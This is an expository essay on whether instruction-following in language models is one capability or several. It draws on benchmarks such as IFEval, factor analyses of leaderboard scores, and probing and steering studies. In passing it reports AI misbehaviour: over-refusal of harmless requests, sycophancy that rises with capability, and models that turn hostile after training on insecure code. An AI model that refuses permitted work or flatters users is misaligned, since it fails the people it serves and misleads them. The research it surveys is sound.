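# Is instruction-following one capability or many in large language models?

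## What it would mean for instruction-following to be one capability

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Companies turn these programs into assistants, which people give instructions such as "answer in French," "stay under 100 words," "never discuss a competitor's prices," or "work through the whole list before stopping." Instruction-following means producing output that meets the instructions in the prompt. Developers often report it as a single ability. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, compares 18 models on six core capabilities, including coding, mathematics, and instruction-following, and uses the score from one test to measure instruction-following.

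Such a column may not measure one thing. A model that always meets a word count may still abandon its operator's rules when a user objects to them. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, describe two possibilities. A model might learn to satisfy each type of constraint separately, or it might learn a general representation of following a rule, whatever the rule is.

### Four kinds of compliance

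Format compliance is meeting stated requirements on the form or wording of an answer. A typical prompt is "Explain how tides work in fewer than 50 words." The word limit is a verifiable constraint, meaning a short program can check it, in this case by counting the words.

Whoever deploys a model writes its system rules in a reserved part of the input, the system prompt. Suppose a shop's system prompt is "Reply only in JSON" (a notation that other software can parse) and a customer writes "Just tell me in a normal sentence whether the blue kettle is in stock." Under an instruction hierarchy, system rules outrank user requests, and user requests outrank text from tools or documents, so the model should reply in JSON. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's version, a "chain of command" among OpenAI, developers and users.

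A model that can satisfy a rule may not obey it when another instruction conflicts with it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of mutually exclusive requirements, such as JSON and plain prose, and tested eight models on them. Without a conflicting instruction, every model met the requirements at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt demanded one thing and the user the other, the share of trials in which the model followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96% across models.

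Refusal is declining a request. A model may refuse for safety ("Write a message that will frighten my ex into dropping the charges") or because it lacks the means ("Book the same hotel as last time", sent to a model with no booking tool and no record of last time). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a fully open family of models, describes training data that deliberately includes refusals of the second kind. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, such as "How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop?"

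OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, requires them to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safe partial answer. On that view, a correct refusal follows a higher-ranking standing rule, even though it looks like disobedience. A test of whether models follow system rules can also largely be a test of refusal. In some scenarios in *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tested 32 model configurations, a user asked about a topic that a system rule barred, and the judge classed about 74% of the responses as refusals.

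Multi-step adherence means following all the applicable instructions over many turns, actions or sub-tasks. A user might say, "Go through these 40 invoices, flag any above £500, keep a log, and do not email anyone." A model may follow the ban on email for 30 invoices and break it on the 31st. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish multi-turn exchanges, which have several user messages, from multi-step ones, which have several tool interactions to complete a single request. They found multi-turn examples easier to synthesise for training, and note that multi-step ones usually correspond to harder tasks.

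### Competence at the task

A model can fail "Give the capital of Australia in capital letters" because it does not know the capital or because it ignores the capitals. Only the latter is a failure of instruction-following. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, found a neat way to pull the two apart. They gave models of the Qwen3.5 family the same question twice, once with the ordinary instruction and once with a perverse one: choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment, or return double the correct number. Their failure rate counts only the items that a model had already answered correctly:

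failure rate = (items where the model gives the true answer under both instructions) ÷ (items where it gives the true answer under the ordinary instruction)

On a set of school reading-comprehension questions, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), failed to follow the perverse instruction on 96% of the items it could solve, while the largest, with 27 billion, failed on 4%. The models had to pick an option in a single prediction step, without writing anything out first, which may have made the instruction harder to obey than in ordinary use. Larger models did not always do better. On one arithmetic set, the 27-billion model was the most accurate but gave the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion model.

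A model that is much better than another at mathematics can also be worse at following format instructions. Shanghai AI Lab reported that DeepSeek-R1 solved 87% of a set of competition mathematics problems and Llama-3.3-70B solved 20%, but Llama scored higher on IFEval, a test of format compliance, by 88.5 to 83.4.

### From text predictor to assistant

The first phase of training, on a vast amount of mostly web text, produces a base model, which continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. In the standard example, given in *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a base model asked for the capital of France may reply with a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines post-training as everything after this first phase.

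Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning. The model still learns to predict the next piece of text, but the text now consists of instructions paired with good responses (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). In preference tuning, people or a model trained to imitate their judgements compare pairs of answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task and training reinforces the attempts that pass an automatic check, which suits word limits and JSON very well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human raters preferred the answers of OpenAI's InstructGPT to those of the underlying GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more often.

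Instruction tuning may simply switch on one ability that the base model already has. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best reason to think so. The study fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,030 good responses with the instructions deleted, so that nothing in the training linked a request to its answer. An automatic judge then compared the result with a normally instruction-tuned copy, where a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The model trained on responses alone won 43% of the time, compared with 2% for the base model. In 80% of cases, the base model already gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the response to some other instruction, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned one did. Training only on poems, or only on school mathematics, also produced a model that would write recipes on request, though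 training only on chess games did not. Even three hand-written rules, which made the base model end sooner, repeat less, and shift the probabilities of 15 words, produced much of the improvement.

The result is striking, but the judge was rating general helpfulness. The experiment shows that going from continuing a text to answering it takes only a small change, and that the parts of this change come together. It did not test word limits, system rules or refusals, and each could still need separate training.

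*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a different argument for unity. On this account, a base model can simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on any single behaviour is then evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code also express a wish to harm people, and why the effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. A conscientious character would presumably follow both word limits and operators' rules. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete the account is.

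The way developers build assistants suggests that instruction-following is several abilities. The supervised stage of Olmo 3 Instruct uses separate datasets for different behaviours, including about 137,000 prompts for precise instruction-following, 110,000 for safety and 228,000 for tool use. OpenAI likewise writes that instruction-following, safety boundaries and other behaviours often need different techniques and fail in different ways. Ettinger and colleagues tested some types of training data one at a time on an earlier model. Extra instruction-following data raised its IFEval score from 61.7 to 74.1, while extra safety data lowered it to 56.0. That drop looks like a general effect of adding any other kind of data, rather than a sign that learning to refuse damages format compliance, because mathematics data lowered the score even more, to 54.0, and code and science data each lowered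 it to 57.3.

### Three senses of "one"

People who call instruction-following one capability may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest version of the claim that instruction-following is one capability is that models that follow one kind of instruction well tend to follow other kinds well. Researchers can test this with just a table of models' benchmark scores, usually by factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated scores. A stronger claim is that the same internal components are responsible for following each kind of instruction. A third claim is that training that improves or damages a model's ability to follow one kind of instruction also changes its ability to follow the others.

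Scores on two abilities can easily correlate across models even if the abilities share no components. If well-funded laboratories buy good data for both mathematics and safety, and poor ones buy neither, mathematics and refusal scores will rise and fall together across their models. For the same reason, a correlation does not predict transfer. Training one of those models on more mathematics data may not change its refusals at all.

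Two instructions can also rely on shared machinery without their scores correlating across models. For example, one counting component might handle both "fewer than 50 words" and "exactly three bullet points". If every model gets the bullet points right, those scores do not vary, so they cannot correlate with the word-limit scores. Training on one instruction may also fail to improve the other. If a model counts well but overlooks length limits buried in a long prompt, training it to notice those limits will not improve its bullet points, because counting was not the problem.

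Training that rewards short answers will probably also raise a model's success on "use no commas", since a shorter answer has fewer places for a comma. This transfer between the two constraints doesn't require a component that handles both.

Real cases are harder to classify. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares versions of Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39% of them. A version trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning on precise instruction-following gave unsafe answers to 10%, compared with 35% for a version trained on mathematics and 56% for one trained on general requests. According to the paper, these are released models with different data and objectives, so the comparison cannot isolate what caused the difference. It therefore cannot show whether learning to follow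 precise instructions, such as word limits, teaches a model to refuse unsafe requests.

### Dissociation

Cleaner evidence comes from dissociations, cases where one kind of compliance changes and another does not. The term is also used in the study of brain injuries. The scores below are invented. Model A is the starting point, and B and C are copies of A after further training on two different datasets.

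| Invented scores (% of items passed) | Format compliance | System rules | Refusal | Multi-step adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84 | 80 | 85 | 62 |
| Model B | 83 | 79 | 47 | 61 |
| Model C | 51 | 78 | 86 | 38 |

From A to B, refusal drops by 38 points and format compliance by one. This single dissociation is weaker evidence of separate abilities than it looks, because refusal might be the more fragile of the two, in which case mild damage to a shared ability would show up there first. Farajidizaji and Raina's sentiment task provides a real example of a single dissociation. Accuracy was high and nearly flat across model sizes, but larger models were much better at following the instruction to report the opposite.

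Model C shows the reverse of Model B's pattern, in that its format compliance collapses while its refusals hold. Together, the two models show a double dissociation. A difference in fragility can't explain it, because each ability holds in one model where the other fails.

The remaining columns are less informative. B and C both still follow system rules, but no model in the table fails only that test, so it might just be easy. In C, multi-step adherence and format compliance drop together. This could be because they depend on a shared ability, or because half the instructions in the multi-step test happen to concern format.

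Even a double dissociation does not establish that two abilities have nothing in common. They may share most of their mechanisms, with B and C each having lost a part that is not shared. In the case of refusal, a double dissociation could even arise from a single variable. Suppose one internal variable sets how readily a model complies with any request. When it is high, the model answers both harmless and harmful requests, and when it is low, the model declines both. Scores for "declines harmful requests" and "answers harmless requests" would then dissociate in both directions.

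### Reading and changing what happens inside

Testing the claim about machinery requires examining the model's internal computations. As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer and position. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list, or vector, holds 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property of the input or the coming output varies. For example, activations might shift one way along a direction when the model is about to answer in JSON and the opposite way when it is about to answer in prose.

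A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. The most basic kind checks whether *w·h + b* is above zero, where *h* is the activation vector and *w* and *b* are learned. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether the model would follow the system rule or the user, using activations from the last position of the prompt, before the model began its response. The best probe reached 97% accuracy. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the wording and which side had asked for what reached 80%, so the activations account for the other 17 points.

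A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. The information could be a byproduct of the model's computation, in which case removing it would not change the model's behavior.

To test whether a model uses a direction *v*, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of *v* to its activations during generation, turning *h* into *h + αv*, and check whether its behaviour changes. On four of the conflicts, Balp-Straffon and colleagues raised obedience to the system rule from 13% to 53% by adding the average of four probe directions. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 16%. Steering can also make the output incoherent. In one setting, 98% of the generations were repetition loops, some of which still passed the automatic check, so the team counted only coherent answers.

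To ablate a direction *v* of length one, an experimenter replaces *h* with *h − (v·h)v*, which removes the component of *h* along *v*. If the behaviour then disappears, it depended on that component. If the behaviour survives, either it did not depend on the component or the model had another way to produce it. Steering can show that a push along the direction is enough to alter the behaviour, which may be possible even if the model seldom relies on that direction. The conclusion also depends on what the experimenter measures afterwards. Rocchetti and Ferrara removed the information that a probe for one task relied on and measured how far the accuracy of another task's probe fell. This tests whether the two probes rely on overlapping information, but not how the removal would change the model's output.

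The most informative test of whether instruction-following is one capability or many is to find a direction in the model's activations using one kind of compliance, intervene on it, and measure the effect on the other three. Refusal is the best-known example of a behavior that a single direction may control.

### IFEval

Most of the numbers in this debate involve IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues built at Google to avoid slow human raters and unreliable model judges, and described in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still calls it a key benchmark. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one or more verifiable constraints of 25 types. Some constraints concern length or keywords, while others require a response entirely in lower case, a title in double angular brackets, a postscript,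 no commas, or a word-for-word repetition of the request before the answer. To make the prompts, the team attached one to three random constraints to a basic request, used a language model to remove impossible combinations and vary the phrasing, and edited the results by hand.

Under strict scoring, a program checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. This fails some responses unfairly, for example when a model puts the required closing phrase in bold and the added asterisks break the match. Loose scoring therefore checks eight versions of the response and passes it if any version passes. The versions are the original and those made by removing the asterisks, the first line ("Sure, here it is:") and the last line, alone or in combination. This lets through some responses that should fail, since one that breaks a word limit may meet it once the program has cut a line. Either method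 can count whole prompts, where every constraint must be met, or individual constraints, so a model's "IFEval score" can be any of four numbers. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 in late 2023 met all constraints in 76.9% of prompts and met 83.6% of individual constraints. Under loose scoring, the figures were 79.3% and 85.4%.

IFEval has also become easy for good models. Ettinger and colleagues report that their best model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, scored 93.8 on it but 68.1 on IFBench, a newer test with 58 types of constraint. Qwen 3 32B scored 86.5 on IFEval and 37.3 on IFBench. So even within format compliance, skill with a familiar list of constraints carries over only partly to a new one.

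IFEval checks only the form of a response. In one of its prompts, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink and wants the answer in under 487 words with three labelled items. A response that met those constraints would pass even if it gave the wrong name and year. Similarly, a refusal written in lower case would pass a prompt whose only constraint was lower case. IFEval doesn't test how a model handles a conflict between an operator's rule and a user's wish, whether it should have declined, or how it behaves after the first reply. A leaderboard that reports IFEval scores as "instruction-following" is therefore reporting only format compliance.

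## What leaderboard scores say about a separate instruction-following factor

On a public leaderboard of more than 4,000 models, IFEval measures something that the tests of mathematics, science and reasoning miss. If those tests fully predicted a model's IFEval score, there would be no separate instruction-following skill to divide into several capabilities. The part of the IFEval score that they don't predict depends much more on how developers tuned a model than on its size.

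### From a table of scores to factors

Imagine a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Factor analysis treats every score in it as depending on a few unobserved quantities, called factors. With a single factor, the formula is

score of model *i* on benchmark *k* = *λₖ · gᵢ* + error

Here *gᵢ* is the model's level on the factor, and the loading *λₖ* is how strongly the benchmark depends on it. If the scores are standardised, two benchmarks should correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.8 leaves 36% unexplained. A factor on which nearly all benchmarks load is called a general factor.

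That unexplained 36% could be a real skill that only this benchmark needs, or it could be noise, and a single column of scores cannot separate the two. Results on individual test items can. If some models pass more IFEval items than their general ability predicts, and this holds whichever IFEval items a researcher happens to pick, then the items must share something else. A bifactor model allows for this by making each item depend on two factors:

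result of model *i* on item *j* = *λⱼ · gᵢ + μⱼ · sᵢₖ* + error

The new term *sᵢₖ* is the model's level on a specific factor, which belongs to benchmark *k* alone, and *μⱼ* is the item's loading on it. Where an item is simply passed or failed, the formula becomes a probability:

P(model *i* passes item *j*) = *σ(aⱼ · gᵢ + cⱼ · sᵢₖ − bⱼ)*

where *bⱼ* is the item's difficulty, *aⱼ* and *cⱼ* play the part of the loadings, and *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take an IFEval item with *a* = *c* = 1 and *b* = 0. A model one unit above average in general ability, and average on the IFEval factor, passes it 73% of the time. So does a model with average general ability that is one unit above average on the IFEval factor. On items like this one the two would get the same IFEval score, but the first would be better at everything else.

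The bifactor model also requires the specific factors to be uncorrelated with the general factor and with each other. The IFEval factor therefore differs from the IFEval score, because it is only what the IFEval items still share after general ability is removed.

### Six structures for one leaderboard

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, fitted this model and five alternatives to data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The data cover 4,287 language models submitted up to March 2025 and almost 88 million responses. Besides IFEval, the leaderboard has five benchmarks: BBH (a mixture of hard reasoning tasks), MATH Level 5 (difficult school mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) and MuSR (reasoning from inconclusive evidence in long stories).

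The benchmarks had far too many items to fit at once, so the team drew a small random set from each benchmark and fitted all six structures to it. They repeated this 400 times so that no conclusion would depend on one particular selection of items.

| Structure | What it assumes | Fit to correlations (CFI) | Prediction of unseen responses (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the rest | 0.31 | 0.90 |
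| One general factor | A single ability explains everything | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability acts through one ability per benchmark | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | A general ability plus an unrelated specific one per benchmark | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the specific abilities may correlate | 0.86 | 0.58 |

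The CFI measures how much better a structure fits the data than a model in which no items correlate, and researchers conventionally want a value of at least 0.95. The AUC is the chance that a response that passed has a higher predicted probability of passing under a structure than one that failed, and guessing would give 0.5.

The structure implicit in leaderboards, with a separate and unrelated ability for each benchmark, explains the correlations worst. A single general factor explains them much better, and adding specific factors improves the fit further. The correlated bifactor structure fits best but predicts unseen responses little better than guessing, a typical sign of overfitting, so Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor structure.

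None of the six reaches 0.95. Hardy and colleagues reply that the usual thresholds come from studies with a few hundred subjects, and that with thousands of models even trivial errors look large. That is fair, but another of their checks gives more reason to doubt benchmark names. When they shuffled the items so that each "benchmark" was a random mixture, the bifactor structure's CFI fell by only about 0.05. Knowing which benchmark an item comes from therefore adds fairly little once the general factor is accounted for.

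The specific factors for IFEval and MATH could be measured much more reliably than those for the other four benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, their estimated reliabilities were 0.68 and 0.62, while the other four were between 0.25 and 0.29. There is hardly any stable skill specific to GPQA, one of those four, apart from general ability, but there does seem to be one specific to IFEval. This is probably the study's best evidence that instruction-following, or at least the format compliance that IFEval tests, is a separate capability.

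### What the IFEval factor depends on

Hardy and colleagues next examined which models have high levels of each factor. They regressed the factors on the number of parameters and the leaderboard's labels for each model, allowing for differences between the people and organisations that submitted the models. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which are close to 1 when an estimate barely changes from one draw of items to another.

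| Difference between models | General factor | IFEval factor | MuSR factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | +1.05 (0.97) | −0.08 (0.39) | +0.04 (0.07) |
| "Chat template" label | −0.22 (0.86) | +1.82 (0.99) | −1.03 (0.47) |
| "Chat" model type | −1.05 (0.64) | −0.84 (0.72) | +0.52 (0.36) |
| "Pretrained only" model type | −1.19 (0.76) | −0.86 (0.91) | +0.70 (0.80) |

Model size has a large effect on the general factor and practically none on the IFEval factor. A 70-billion-parameter model will usually still do better on IFEval than a 7-billion one, because IFEval items also depend on general ability. But size does not seem to bring any extra advantage on IFEval beyond its effect on general ability.

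The chat-template label, by contrast, is associated with a very large and very stable rise in the IFEval factor. A chat template marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply should begin. Hardy and colleagues treat the label as a sign of instruction tuning, and conclude that gains on this factor come almost entirely from particular tuning choices.

The "chat" label has a coefficient of −0.84, which is surprising because it covers models trained with human preferences or similar methods, and these ought to follow instructions well. The coefficient is probably a comparison with a model type left out of the table, since the published code treats model type as one variable with several categories. "Pretrained only" has almost the same coefficient, −0.86, so chat models and raw pretrained models differ by only 0.02 on the IFEval factor before the template label is included. A chat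 model with a template comes out 1.84 above a pretrained model without one. The −0.84 is therefore not evidence that preference training damages instruction-following.

The template label is harder to interpret. It may identify models that have been instruction-tuned, or it may only show that the test prompts were in the format the model was trained on. A matching format would also raise scores, even if the model were no more skilled. Hardy and colleagues warn that the quality of the leaderboard's metadata is unknown and that none of these estimates should be taken as causal. Uploaders may also mislabel their models. Random mislabeling would normally shrink a coefficient, so it is unlikely to have produced one as large as 1.82, but it could easily distort the smaller ones.

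On MuSR, the template label has the opposite effect. Hardy and colleagues suggest a possible "alignment tax," in which training models to follow explicit instructions weakens looser kinds of reasoning. The coefficient is large, at −1.03, but its reliability is only 0.47, so it varies a lot with the choice of items. The MuSR factor is also one of the poorly measured factors. The paper's text describes a small decline in this factor as models grow, but its table of coefficients gives a slope of +0.04 with almost no reliability. These results are weak evidence for the trade-off, though it is reasonable to test by experiment.

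### A causal chain with instruction-following in the middle

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, used the same leaderboard to make a bolder claim. They began with principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis that finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variance. Across 4,576 models and the six benchmarks, the first component captured 76% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 6%. Three numbers per model therefore capture about 97% of the variance in the six scores.

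However, the components were not the same for every base model. Separate analyses of the entries descended from each of the eight most common base models gave nearly identical components for five of them, all from the Llama 3 and Qwen families at 7 to 14 billion parameters. Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B gave different ones. Pooling every model on a leaderboard can hide such differences, and it can also create correlations only because some base models are better than others at everything.

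Jin and colleagues therefore looked at variation among the descendants of each base model. For each one, their algorithm finds statistically independent sources of variation in the scores. It then searches for a single set of factors, and a single ordering of them, in which every factor depends only on its own source and on the factors before it. The result was a chain of three:

general capability → instruction-following → mathematics

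The names come from the benchmarks that each factor tracks. BBH and MMLU-Pro contribute most to the first factor, the second follows IFEval closely, and the third is almost identical to MATH. For descendants of Llama-3-8B, the equation for the middle factor is

*z₂* = 2.76 *z₁* + 24 *ε₂*

where *z₁* is general capability and *ε₂* is the middle factor's own source, scaled to have a variance of one. The weight of 24 is large. The other two factors' own sources have weights between about 4 and 7 in all four of the base models in the final analysis, and the middle factor's has weights between 16 and 24. So most of the variation in instruction-following among models with the same base does not come from general capability. This agrees with Hardy and colleagues, though it is hardly an independent confirmation, since both studies analysed much the same models and the same six tests.

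The causal arrows are inferred from benchmark scores, without an experiment that raised one ability and measured the effect on the others. This inference is valid only if several assumptions hold. Benchmark scores must be weighted sums of a few factors, with the same weights for every base model. The factors must influence each other linearly, in one direction, and in the same order for each base model. The sources of variation in the factors must be close to independent, and each must act directly on only one factor. Holding the base model fixed must also remove any other common cause that makes abilities rise together. This last assumption is doubtful, because a developer who uses better instruction data may also use better mathematics data.

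The choice of base models also makes the result look stronger. The assumptions held best after the team dropped Qwen2-7B and kept four of the five similar bases, which gave a violation score of 0.04 (0 is perfect). Jin and colleagues state that the causal conclusions apply only to those four. The middle factor is also less specific than its name suggests, since MATH enters it with a weight of 0.77, compared with 0.93 for IFEval. The third factor is nearly identical to the MATH score, so some of the link between the two factors may come from how they are constructed.

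To test the chain more directly, the team fine-tuned four base models on IFEval itself.

| Base model | IFEval, before → after | BBH, before → after | MATH, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.12 → 0.50 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 → 0.50 | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.23 → 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.36 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.63 | 0.29 → 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.16 → 0.63 | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.13 → 0.12 |

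BBH hardly moved, as the chain predicts, because instruction-following comes after general capability in the chain. The results gave weaker support for the link from instruction-following to mathematics. MATH rose by five and three points in the Qwen models, stayed flat in Llama-3-8B, and fell by a point in Gemma, which is outside the four bases that the chain is meant to describe. Jin and colleagues see these results as support, and note that the estimated link is also stronger for Qwen. They suggest that mathematics problems demand careful reading and a correctly formatted answer. If so, a mathematics benchmark partly measures format compliance, and a model can gain on MATH without getting better at mathematics.

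The more secure finding is the dissociation. Training can move IFEval by 17 to 47 points while general reasoning stays where it was.

### Studies that find one dominant dimension

An early factor analysis of language models, by Burnell and colleagues in 2023, suggested that benchmark scores reflect several distinct abilities. More recent work on larger pools of models often finds that one factor is nearly enough to explain the scores.

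Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis modelled on Burnell's, using scores for 156 models from the testing company Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks, and a comparison with random data gave no reason to add a second. IFBench, the newer test of format compliance, had a loading of 0.861 on this factor, close to the 0.870 of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The general factor therefore accounts for about 74% of the variance in IFBench scores (the square of the loading), so in this pool a model's overall ability is a good guide to how well it meets format constraints.

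Still, this analysis could hardly have found a separate instruction-following factor even if there was one. It used one score per benchmark, and a factor can explain a correlation between benchmarks only if it affects at least two of them. IFBench was the only dedicated instruction-following test, so any separate skill would have ended up in the remaining 26%, along with the noise. Hardy and colleagues could examine that remainder because they had results for individual items.

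The two pools also contain different sorts of model. The Open LLM Leaderboard mixes raw pretrained models, hobbyists' merges and full chat assistants, which vary widely in how much instruction tuning they have had. Artificial Analysis mostly tests models that people use as assistants, nearly all of which have had a lot of it. A skill that comes from tuning will therefore stand out more as a separate factor in the first pool than in the second. Both results are valid, because how separate instruction-following is depends on which models are compared.

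The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one index of capability. Its paper *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component of these data captures about half the variance, and that all its main weights are positive. The second component is only borderline significant. Models score higher on it if they do well at operating a computer or completing office tasks, and lower if they do well on video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. None of the benchmarks with large weights on either component is a dedicated test of instruction-following. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which may have made the scores look more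 orderly than they are.

Epoch AI describes two ways a dominant first component could arise in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, but customers want all of them, so every developer works to improve them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

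The same doubt applies to IFBench's high loading, which could reflect either general ability or well-funded developers' spending on instruction data.

### When every model gets the same training

One way to tell these apart is to remove the differences in training. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned 61 open models on each of 24 benchmarks' own training data before testing them, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. A model may top a leaderboard simply because its developer trained it on similar questions, and giving every model the same preparation is meant to cancel this advantage.

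The average agreement between pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.51 to 0.74, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The first principal component's share of the variance grew from 69% to 85%, and from 73% to 93% among Qwen models alone. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the smaller components in ordinary leaderboard data mostly reflect how much each model had been trained on each type of task.

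The IFEval factor fits that description closely, because it barely depends on model size and varies with a label connected with tuning. If equal preparation removes most of the differences between science, reading and mathematics benchmarks, it might also remove the instruction-following factor. In that case, the factor would exist only because some developers have done the relevant training and others have not.

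None of the 24 benchmarks tests instruction-following, so the study leaves open whether it is a separate factor. Jin and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment offers a small hint, because it gave four models the same training on IFEval. Before training, the four ranked in the same order on IFEval as on BBH, with Qwen2.5-14B first and Llama-3-8B last. After training, the gap between best and worst on IFEval shrank from 24 points to 13, as equal training should cause. But Gemma-2-9B rose from third place to first, ahead of a Qwen model that scores about ten points higher on BBH, so the ranking no longer matched general ability as BBH measures it. Four models are far too few to settle the question, and training on IFEval may reward memorizing its prompts. A proper test would train dozens of models on one set of constraints and test them on another.

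Even if the factor vanished under equal training, that would not make instruction-following the same thing as general ability. A little training in following instructions might bring every model up to the level its general ability allows, but the models would still need that training, and training in algebra might not replace it. Differences in training also matter to anyone choosing among released models, because they lead to differences in behaviour.

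### What a single test cannot show

Each of these datasets has at most one dedicated test of instruction-following. That is enough to show that instruction-following differs from reasoning, but not that it is a single capability.

The bifactor structure gives each benchmark exactly one specific factor, so all of IFEval's constraints share a factor by design. None of the six structures that Hardy and colleagues compared allowed IFEval to split into, say, a length skill and a wording skill. IFEval's items have a good deal in common (reliability 0.68), but they could still form smaller groups that differ from one another.

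One test also can't show whether the shared part is a skill or a feature of the test. IFEval's items share a scoring program and a style of prompt, and they may all benefit from the right chat template. Hardy and colleagues give "format adherence" as an example of a hidden trait that could affect items in several benchmarks and distort the factors. The case for a real skill would be much stronger if a second test, written by other people and scored in another way, loaded on the same factor.

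The Open LLM Leaderboard has no tests of system rules, refusal or multi-step adherence, so researchers can't tell from its scores whether those abilities all share the IFEval factor or each have their own. To find out, they have to give the same models several different tests of instruction-following and see which scores rise and fall together.

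## Whether models that obey one kind of instruction obey the others

Models that do well on one test of format compliance usually do well on another. Models that follow system rules when users' instructions conflict with them also tend to ignore instructions planted in documents. The correlations are much weaker, and sometimes negative, when one of the two tests measures refusal. However, few of the studies behind these findings control for general capability, and doing so can remove most of a high correlation.

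### Taking out general capability

Most of the studies report Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 when two tests put the models in the same order to −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. A general factor alone can make two tests rank models similarly. A partial correlation estimates what remains after allowing for it:

partial correlation = (*r* − *ab*) ÷ √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

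Here *r* is the correlation between the two tests, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with general capability. Suppose the two tests correlate at 0.80 and each correlates at 0.85 with capability. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. The formula gives 0.0775 ÷ 0.2775, so the correlation between the tests after controlling for capability is only about 0.28.

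The answer depends on how researchers measure capability. If they control for a poor measure, some differences in capability still affect the results. But if mathematics tests partly measure format compliance, as Jin and colleagues suggest, controlling for scores on those tests removes some of the instruction-following that researchers want to study.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety tests measure anything besides capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of its scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and correlated it with the models' scores on safety tests. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, correlated with capability at 0.79. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, correlated at 0.62. The capability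 benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

Both of those tests measure instruction-following only loosely, since a voter may prefer the better-informed answer to the more obedient one. Scores on other tests in the study did not rise with capability. Avoiding sycophancy, the habit of repeating back the answer a user seems to want, had a correlation of −0.67 with capability, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Greater capability therefore does not necessarily improve every kind of compliance.

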